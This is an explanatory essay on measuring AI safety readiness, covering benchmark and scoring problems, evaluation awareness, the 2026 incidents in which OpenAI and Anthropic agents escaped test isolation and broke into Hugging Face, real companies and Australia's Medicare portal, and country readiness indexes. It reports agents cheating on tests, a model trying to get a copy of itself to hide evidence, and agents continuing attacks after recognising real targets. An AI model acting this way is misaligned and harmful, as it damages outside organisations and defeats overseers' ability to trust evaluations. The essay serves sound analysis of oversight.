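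A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate strongly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, even if nobody worked on safety. The sample ranged from very small models to large ones, and a wide range tends to strengthen correlations. The correlation could be weaker among the leading developers' models, which are closer in capability.

More recent evidence raises other doubts about safety scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that nearly all leading developers report capability benchmarks but that reporting on safety and fairness remains sparse. Several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on the safety benchmark AILuminate under normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The report also cites studies in which training that improved one property,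 such as safety, worsened another, such as accuracy. A company could therefore publish only the scores that improved.

### How a scoring rule can decide the result

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, usually estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

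METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, which is at least 23 times the first figure and far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

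Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

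Scoring rules matter even when a model does not cheat. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the other measure had a 20.1% correlation. A developer that reported the Brier score could therefore appear to have made its model better at judging its own limits when it had mainly made the model more accurate.

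### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently in ordinary use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run.

This could distort a score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. Researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8% if it recognises 2% of tests, but 7.9% if it recognises 20.6%. Its misbehaviour would seem to have fallen by almost a fifth, although its behaviour outside tests had not changed. These misbehaviour rates are invented, and the real effect could be larger or smaller.

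METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A better test result could then mean either that the model is safer or that it hides its behaviour better. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish the two, and that doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

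### What tests can still reveal

Tests are better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. Breaking into a realistic practice network shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have needed better instructions or more attempts, or may not have tried. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it answer several times and keeping the best answer.

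More testing helps, but rare behaviour is hard to rule out. A model that does something dangerous in 1% of uses still has about a 5% chance of doing nothing dangerous in 300 independent tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 clean results are only moderately strong evidence against a rate that would produce 10,000 dangerous acts in a million uses. The evidence is even weaker if the model can recognise the tests.

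A test result that suggests danger can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so these tests are no longer strong evidence that the models pose little risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. But a model that answers questions well may not be much help in a laboratory, so the tests do not prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

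The tests were still useful. When results left Anthropic unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, the company introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

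## What did the grades miss when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Several of the break-ins happened before the Future of Life Institute published those grades, but none were publicly known at the time.

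### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. In one test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models, running as agents, were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers.

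A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating but carried on because they wrongly expected the test to check how they found it.

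OpenAI had some warning. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the people who handled it did not know how significant the earlier signs were. They repaired the system and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight after the attack.

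Outsiders checked part of this account. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, according to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026). Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

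However, OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June, which the public knows about mainly from OpenAI's own report. The report is fairly unflattering, though, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble.

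### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. All six runs involved test environments from a contractor, Irregular.

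Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs of that test, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

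Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This may be right, but it does not help the company's case on safety readiness, because readiness includes running tests without harming outsiders. Anthropic says it could have helped to check every route to the internet before the tests and to watch the tests as they ran.

### The Medicare portal

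On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal had blocked the agent from certain information, and the agent found a way round the block. It read some non-public files. OpenAI said these contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

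The delay in reporting the break-in caused more anger than the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency running Medicare uses for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard of the break-in nine days after the email was sent.

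OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The Australian government's readiness was also in doubt. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the agent (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

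### How long detection and notification took

The table below counts days from the first known break-in in each case, with a range where a company has not published an exact date. Medicare dates are Australian.

| Case | Break-in | Developer knew | Victim told | Days from break-in to developer knowing | Days from break-in to victim being told | Days from knowing to telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
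| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 9 | 9–10 | 0–1 |
| Earliest of the Claude cases (Anthropic) | April | 24 July | 27 July | 85–114 | 88–117 | 3 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 | 83 | At least 29 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives the dates for the Medicare case as 18 June in the US and 10 September in Australia, which would make the delay 84 days.

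Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for longer than either of OpenAI's, but Anthropic contacted the victims three days after finding it. It had not managed to reach one of the three organisations when it published its report. OpenAI probably found the Medicare break-in sooner, then waited at least four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. A measure that combined detection and notification would hide this difference between the two companies.

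Hugging Face was the only victim known to have noticed a break-in itself. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days before a security alert at OpenAI led OpenAI to its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, noted that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen logins and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

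OpenAI seems to have become faster since then. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Kwon told the inquiry in October that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. If so, an important part of OpenAI's readiness changed within a few months without any change in its grade.

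### Which weaknesses the Index covered

Four weaknesses contributed to these cases. The right-hand column shows the closest match to each in the Future of Life Institute's published findings and its advice to the nine companies.

| Weakness | Where it mattered | Nearest coverage in the Index |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of test environments | Hugging Face and all three Claude cases | No mention |
| Monitoring of agents | All the cases | Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, noted under Existential Safety |
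| Control of contractors | The Claude cases | Testing by outsiders counted in a company's favour, with no mention of how securely they ran the tests |
| Duty to notify | Medicare | Advice that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a danger threshold |

The advice on notification would not have covered Medicare, because it concerned a model's capabilities, not harm the model had done to others. The institute came closer when it also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before staff use them widely. An internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but it was still being tested, so even a company that followed this advice could have had the same accident.

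The Index may have rewarded the activity that led to some of the break-ins. OpenAI led the Risk Assessment domain partly because it ran a broader set of tests than its competitors. Both the Hugging Face attack and the Claude cases happened during tests of dangerous capabilities. A company that ran no such tests would have avoided this kind of accident but received a lower grade. Developers should still test their models, because otherwise they would learn about dangerous abilities only after release. But their grades should also depend on whether they run the tests safely.

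Relying on public documents made these weaknesses harder to see. Model cards mostly describe released models, so they reveal little about a research model kept inside the company. The cards contained no warning about released models either. The experts had read about Opus 4.7's biology and chemistry tests, but the model broke into a real company during a different test.

### Do the incidents discredit the ranking?

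The Index's two top-ranked companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short at preventing, detecting and containing harm. Their mistakes were fairly ordinary. OpenAI did not act on a warning and left its monitoring off, and Anthropic did not check whether a test environment was connected to the internet. Anyone who relied on the Index to find a company that could contain its agents would have been badly misled.

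However, the Index gave neither company more than a C+, and the experts thought even the leaders' plans for controlling advanced AI were inadequate. The institute does not claim to forecast incidents, and it could not have counted break-ins that the companies had not yet discovered. Specialists were also surprised, including one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

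These points are a reasonable defence of the letter grades but a weaker defence of the ranking, because readers will naturally assume that a company in first place is less likely to have a serious accident than one in ninth. The known incidents seem to contradict that assumption, but they are poor evidence about how the companies compare.

One reason is that the number of incidents the public knows about depends on how hard each company looks and how much it admits:

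known incidents = actual incidents × share the company finds × share of those it discloses

Suppose one company has 10 incidents, finds 8 and discloses 6. Another has 20, finds 4 and discloses 1. Judged by disclosed incidents, the first will appear six times as dangerous, although it had half as many incidents. The 2026 cases suggest that this effect is large in practice. Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it.

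Searching is also expensive. Information Age reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 GPUs. It had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Few of the lower-ranked companies could easily afford such a search. A company that has not searched may honestly say that it knows of no incidents, but this is much weaker evidence than the same statement after a thorough review. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had looked through hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases.

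The leading companies also have more opportunities for accidents, because they run very large numbers of highly capable agents. A weaker model might fail to escape from the same badly isolated environment, which would make its developer look safer than it is. This difference in capability probably matters more for the Hugging Face attack, where the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, than for the Claude cases. Claude used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and the less capable agents of lower-ranked companies could probably do the same.

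None of this shows that the lower-ranked companies have had hidden break-ins. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly argued in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that two companies' disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Disclosure bias makes the incidents weak evidence against the ranking, but it doesn't support the ranking either.

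### What would a fair test of the grades need?

Testing whether the grades predict incidents requires incidents that began after the grading, and the 2026 cases only partly qualify. Anthropic's earliest break-ins happened before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The Medicare break-in came about two weeks later, and the Hugging Face attack in July grew out of behaviour that had started in May.

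The test would also need to define an incident the same way for every company. METR had documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those cases include agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions, as well as agents that escaped from test environments. A simple count would give a faked result the same weight as the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers would also have to decide whether Anthropic's four runs against the same company were one incident or four.

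Any comparison of incidents would then have to account for how much each company used its agents. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about 43 per million. That rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's record, because Anthropic counted only cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, while OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs of many kinds.

Even with good data, a fair test would take a long time. Suppose companies with low grades had twice as many incidents as companies with high grades for the same amount of agent use. Researchers would need about 70 independent incidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to check whether the grades predicted incidents better than a simple measure such as the capability of a company's models.

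Outsiders would need to examine every company equally closely. US government auditors tried something like this in spring 2026, when they secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. They got usable information from all four in less than 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The chatbots' makers had grades from C+ to F in the Index, but the result does not show that their safeguards are equally weak, because the auditors gave two chatbots one scenario and the other two a different one. The auditors also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the companies.

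A legal duty to report incidents would reduce disclosure bias, although companies would still find only the incidents they looked for. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome such a duty. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks, including one that officials consider reporting deadlines. The review did not itself require companies to report anything (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

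## How are countries scored for AI readiness, and do such scores predict anything?

AI readiness can mean that a country is ready to use AI, for example in its hospitals, schools and tax offices. It can also mean safety readiness, the ability to deal with harm from AI. Several well-known rankings combine the two, although a country can be strong on one and weak on the other.

The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the *Government AI Readiness Index*, which scores countries separately on using AI in the public sector and on resilience, meaning how well they manage AI's social, economic and security risks. In the latest edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), the United Arab Emirates scores 97 out of 100 for public-sector use but only 43 for resilience, while Kenya scores 62 and 71. The Emirates still rank 19th overall and Kenya 68th, mainly because the Emirates have much better computing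 infrastructure and a more developed AI industry.

### The Global Index for AI Safety

The main index devoted to safety readiness came out on 7 February 2025. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Index for AI Safety*, scored 40 countries. The authors come from Chinese research institutes, including the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Chinese national and city authorities funded the work. The index has six pillars, which contain 12 dimensions:

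| Pillar | What the researchers look at |
|---|---|
| Governance environment | A United Nations agency's cybersecurity score, and the number of AI incidents, which lowers a country's score |
| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks and similar bodies |
| Governance instruments | National laws relating to AI safety, and technical or policy frameworks |
| Research | Papers and patents on AI safety |
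| International participation | Involvement of government, industry and academia in ten summits, statements and meetings |
| Existential safety | The government's plans for existential risks from AI (60%), and grades for the country's AI companies (40%) |

The United States came first with 76.0 out of 100, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7), South Korea (70.3) and Japan (66.6). Peru came last with 15.8. Scores fall sharply in the middle of the table, from 40.2 for the Netherlands in 12th place to 27.9 for Argentina in 13th.

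Having a national safety institution seems to matter a great deal to a country's ranking. The researchers found such institutions in nine countries, and eight of those took the top eight places. The ninth was Argentina, whose entry is the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, a unit of the security ministry that uses AI for police work such as predicting crimes and monitoring social media. The researchers cite an Argentine government page about new tools for fighting cybercrime. The unit does not test AI models or prepare the country for their failures.

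The mistake probably raised Argentina's score a lot. The researchers do not state the pillars' weights, but a related index by the same team weights its pillars equally. If this one does too, and if having an institution earns full marks, the police unit contributed 16.7 of Argentina's 27.9 points, and Argentina would have come last without it.

The list of laws has similar problems. None of its 14 laws and bills mentions AI in its title. The American entry is a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyber threats. Canada's is a cybersecurity bill that lapsed when the prime minister suspended parliament, a month before the index came out. The index lists no law for France or the Netherlands, although the European Union's AI Act applies in both and its first bans took effect five days before the index came out. The researchers acknowledge that most of the laws concern cybersecurity and information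 security. Their main text and appendix are also inconsistent about whether New Zealand or Singapore has both a law and a framework.

International participation is a weak measure for many countries. Ten of the 40, including Norway, Poland and South Africa, got credit only for the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence open letter that individuals sign. A few signatures from a country's professors are almost no evidence of what its government could do in an emergency.

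The existential safety pillar takes its company grades from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 AI Safety Index, so it has the same weaknesses as those grades. The index graded only six companies, and only the United States and the United Kingdom had one with a grade above F. Every government scored zero for its plans, so a country without a leading AI company could not earn any points in this pillar, even though having no such company might make some kinds of accident less likely.

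The incident count may also mislead. It comes from an OECD database of incidents in the news, where the yearly total rose from 366 in 2022 to 7,979 in 2024. Greater press interest probably explains much of this 22-fold rise, which came just after the launch of ChatGPT, though some of it must reflect real harm because many more people were using AI. If so, a country with an active press would look more dangerous than one where nobody reports incidents.

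Oxford Insights gives Denmark the highest resilience score of 195 countries, but the safety index ranks it 37th of 40. Some disagreement is reasonable because the two teams define their subjects somewhat differently and published almost a year apart. But a gap this large suggests that at least one of them is not measuring how well Denmark would cope with a serious AI failure.

### Four other indexes

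In July 2025, much the same team published a broader index, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It uses 43 indicators to score 40 countries on AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. Safety is a small part of the index, which also gives countries points for AI research, industry, open-source software and public optimism about AI.

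China overtook the United States for first place in this index, with 70.1 points to 69.9. The researchers attribute the American fall mainly to the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which lowered the country's score for legislation. Under their rules, a country gets 100 points for a comprehensive AI law in force and 50 for one still in draft. That indicator is one of three in its dimension, and losing half its points would lower a country's overall score by at least a quarter of a point, which is more than the gap between the two countries.

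The evidence is mixed on whether a team with Chinese state funding favours China. The team put China third for safety. Another index, which a Chinese research centre presented in July 2026, put the United States first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

The Oxford Insights index covers far more countries than either of the Beijing indexes. It has 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Until the 2025 edition, it measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The guiding question is now "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?", so a change in a country's rank since the previous edition may reflect the new question. China rose from 23rd to 8th, and Oxford Insights thinks its true position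 is higher, because much of what China does is hard to observe from outside.

The first version of that edition, published in December 2025, contained wrong scores. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that the Philippines ranked 49th, South Korea 8th and Taiwan 26th. Oxford Insights published a corrected version a month later, which ranked the Philippines 43rd, South Korea 5th and Taiwan 31st. By then, many newspapers and ministries had probably already used the old ranks.

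The *Global Index on Responsible AI* focuses on human rights. Its second edition, published in July 2026, covers 135 countries. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the centre hired one local expert in each country to collect evidence, producing more than 68,000 data points. The experts looked at government policy and its implementation, the work of civil society groups, and wider conditions in the country. Norway scored highest, at 74.66, and the average was about 35.

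The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries and has four parts: digital infrastructure, innovation and economic integration, human capital and labour market policies, and regulation and ethics. Reviewers disagree about what the index measures. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, treats it as a measure of how well a society could adapt to disruption. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) describes it as a measure of readiness to adopt AI.

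| Index | What it mainly measures | Countries | First place | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index for AI Safety | Safety institutions, rules and research | 40 | United States | 1st | 3rd |
| AGILE Index | AI development and governance | 40 | China | 2nd | 1st |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Government's ability to benefit the public with AI | 195 | United States | 1st | 8th |
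| Global Index on Responsible AI | Protection of human rights | 135 | Norway | Below 15th | Below 15th |
| AI Preparedness Index | Ability of the economy to adopt AI and adapt to it | 174 | Singapore | 3rd | 29th |

### How weights decide a ranking

Nearly all composite indexes use the same formula:

country's score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the country's value on one indicator, scaled so that different units become comparable, and each w is that indicator's weight. The weights add up to 1. One common way to scale an indicator is

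s = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

so the worst country gets 0 and the best gets 100. The AGILE Index instead uses

s = 50 + 25 × (country's value − average value) ÷ standard deviation

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 100. An average country gets 50, and a country two standard deviations above the average gets 100.

Suppose an index has two indicators. One is the number of AI laws and policies, which ranges from 0 to 20 across all countries. The other is the share of government agencies that have rehearsed an AI failure, which ranges from 0% to 50%. Two invented countries have these results:

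| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and policies | 18 (scaled: 90) | 8 (scaled: 40) |
| Agencies that have rehearsed | 10% (scaled: 20) | 30% (scaled: 60) |
| Score if laws count for 60% | 62 | 48 |
| Score if laws count for 30% | 41 | 54 |

Country A ranks above Country B only if laws count for more than about 44% of the score. The right weight depends on how much each indicator contributes to readiness, which nobody has measured.

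Scaling can also reverse the ranking, even if the weights stay the same. With equal weights, Country A leads Country B by 55 to 50. If the best country in the world had rehearsed in only 30% of its agencies instead of 50%, Country B's scaled value would rise from 60 to 100. Country B would then lead by 70 to 62, even though neither country had changed.

Adding up scores also lets a strength cancel a weakness. Country A's many laws make up for its lack of practice, which makes little sense if an agency that hasn't rehearsed can't carry out those laws in an emergency. A geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, is pulled down more by low scores and would give Country A 42 and Country B 49.

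The choice of weights also affects real rankings. Oxford Insights' overall scores are not plain averages of its six pillars. Averaging the pillars equally would keep the United States, France and the United Kingdom in the top three, but would move Denmark up from 11th to 5th and China down from 8th to 12th. A difference of a few places therefore means little, although no sensible weights would close the gap between the top and the bottom of the table.

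### Counting laws instead of using them

Most indexes count laws, strategies and institutions because these are easy to find. The count is weak evidence that anyone enforces the laws or that the institutions have enough staff. Such indicators also stop being useful once nearly every country meets them. The AGILE Index gives 100 points for publishing a national AI strategy, and all 40 countries it covers have one, so the indicator no longer distinguishes between them.

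The Global Index on Responsible AI now distinguishes having a policy from carrying it out. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a country had a relevant framework, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. In Africa, the figure was 66% for policies on jobs and skills but 20% for those on ethics and sustainability. Of 215 recent frameworks, 164 were not legally binding. A budget or a consultation counts as evidence of implementation, so the evidence can be fairly thin, but it is a closer measure of safety readiness than a published strategy.

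Governments' own use of AI shows the same gap. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* reports that 30 of 36 member countries have an institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 13 offer officials training in using AI in public services. ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* examines how public servants use AI in their daily work. This is a better test of adoption than counting strategies, though we can learn little from it about how a ministry would handle an AI accident.

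Stanford HAI reports that government-backed AI safety institutes have spread to more countries. A good institute could improve readiness by testing models and advising ministers. But a yes-or-no indicator gives a country the same score whether its institute has two hundred researchers and access to unreleased models or only a website and a director. Staff numbers, budgets and the number of models tested before release would be more informative.

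Some indicators are even less related to their labels. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) uses 18 national indicators and lists two under "Safety": the total computing power used to train a country's AI models and the total number of parameters in those models. Both measure how much AI a country builds, and building more could raise the risk as easily as lower it.

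### Rich countries and high scores

Rich countries tend to do well in these indexes. Levy Yeyati compared seven of them with national income, mostly using their 2023 and 2024 editions. In his regressions, countries with twice the income per person scored about five points higher on the Oxford, IMF and responsible AI indexes. Income and whether a country is in Latin America together explained 39% of the variation in the Oxford scores and 43% in the IMF's. The link with income was much weaker for some other indexes, including Stanford University's index of AI research and investment.

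The link between national income and readiness scores is probably partly real, because money pays for regulators, engineers and reliable computer systems. It may also partly reflect how researchers collect evidence, since rich countries publish more statistics and more documents in English, which makes their achievements easier to find. Any test of whether a readiness score predicts outcomes should therefore check whether it does so better than income alone, because income data are free and available for almost every country.

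Levy Yeyati argues that the indexes are especially unfair to Latin America. Even after he adjusted for income, Latin American and Caribbean countries scored nine points lower in the Oxford index and almost 13 points lower in the responsible AI index. He thinks much of the gap reflects poor measurement. Uruguay has excellent digital public services, for example, but many indexes give more weight to patents and research papers, and some of the region's work exists only in Spanish or Portuguese.

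This is plausible, but the regressions cannot show it, because a region that really is less prepared would produce the same result. Levy Yeyati himself concludes that the region is falling behind. The regression results may also look more certain than they are. One of his comparisons lists 306 countries outside Latin America, which is more than exist, apparently because some appear more than once, and the regressions may use the same data.

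His evidence that the indexes disagree is stronger. Across five of them, the average correlation was 0.47 out of a possible 1. It fell to 0.33 when he added the AGILE Index and the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. Estonia came 5th in the IMF's index and 32nd in one by Tortoise Media, a British news company. The Oxford and IMF indexes agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.93, but this is less reassuring because both correlate with income.

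An index of start-ups and an index of workers' rights should rank countries differently, but officials and journalists often treat all such indexes as measures of "AI readiness". Levy Yeyati also found that the indexes disagree even in the parts meant to measure the same thing, such as research and innovation, where the average correlation was only 0.58.

### Investing for the index

Rankings affect reputations and investment, so governments have reason to improve their scores in the easiest way. Levy Yeyati calls this investing "for the index". His clearest example is Saudi Arabia, whose 2024 strategy included the goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. He also reports anecdotal evidence that some Latin American governments published AI strategies that had almost no funding, and wrote them in English to attract the attention of index makers.

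Such a target can still do some good, since a minister who wants a better rank may be able to persuade the finance ministry to fund a regulator the country needed anyway. But a strategy document costs far less than a trained response team and often earns as many points.

Levy Yeyati proposes two tools in place of the current rankings. The first, CoRPI, is a composite index that would break existing indexes into their parts, remove duplicates and combine the rest into six equally weighted pillars. Anyone could change the weights and see the effect. Under the second, the Adaptive AI Readiness Index, every country would report on a few foundations, such as infrastructure and skills, and on how well it learns from experience. Each country would then choose further modules to suit its priorities, such as research, economic growth, social protection or rural development. This index would not rank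 countries. He suggests a 12-month trial in Latin America.

Dropping the ranking would remove one reason to game the scores, and his rule that lenders should not make finance conditional on the results would remove another. However, a government that chooses its own modules and weights can pick goals it is about to meet. The adaptive index would also make it harder to compare countries, which many readers want an index to do. Neither tool would do much to measure safety readiness unless it tested how governments respond to AI failures.

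### The health security ranking before COVID-19

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these AI indexes predicts how well countries cope with AI failures. The best precedent comes from public health, where the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, using 140 questions that researchers answered from public information. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was 40.2, and the makers warned that no country was fully prepared.

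COVID-19 began spreading within months. The United States eventually recorded more than a million deaths and the United Kingdom more than 200,000, while New Zealand, which had ranked 35th, kept deaths very low for two years.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in the journal *Epidemiology and Infection*, compared countries' scores on the index with how quickly each country detected its first case and with its reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. They did the same for the Joint External Evaluation, a World Health Organization scheme in which outside experts assess a country's health defences. The two sets of scores were closely correlated (0.82). But both had weak positive correlations with deaths (0.31 and 0.37), so countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, neither score predicted deaths, but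 each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *PLOS ONE*, ranked OECD members on their pandemic performance, using measures that included cases, deaths and testing, and compared this with their rank in the index. Some high-scoring countries did worse than their scores suggested, and some lower-scoring ones did better. Comparing mostly rich countries reduces the effect of income, but it also narrows the range of scores, which makes any real link harder to find.

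Both studies used official counts from the first months of the pandemic. A country with few laboratories misses many of its COVID-19 deaths, so poor preparation can itself lower the number it reports. Poor countries also tend to have young populations, and young people were much less likely to die of the disease. Both problems make low-scoring countries appear to have handled the pandemic better than they did.

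Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, tried to correct for both. They replaced official counts with estimates of excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would have been normal without the pandemic. They then adjusted for age by calculating a ratio for each country:

mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ deaths expected from the country's age structure

They calculated expected deaths by applying a reference country's death rate at each age to each country's population. Suppose a country with an older population had 2,000 excess deaths per million people and one with a younger population had 1,000. If their age structures implied 2,500 and 500 deaths per million, their ratios of excess to expected deaths would be 0.8 and 2.0. The younger country would have done much worse after accounting for age, even though its excess death rate was half as high.

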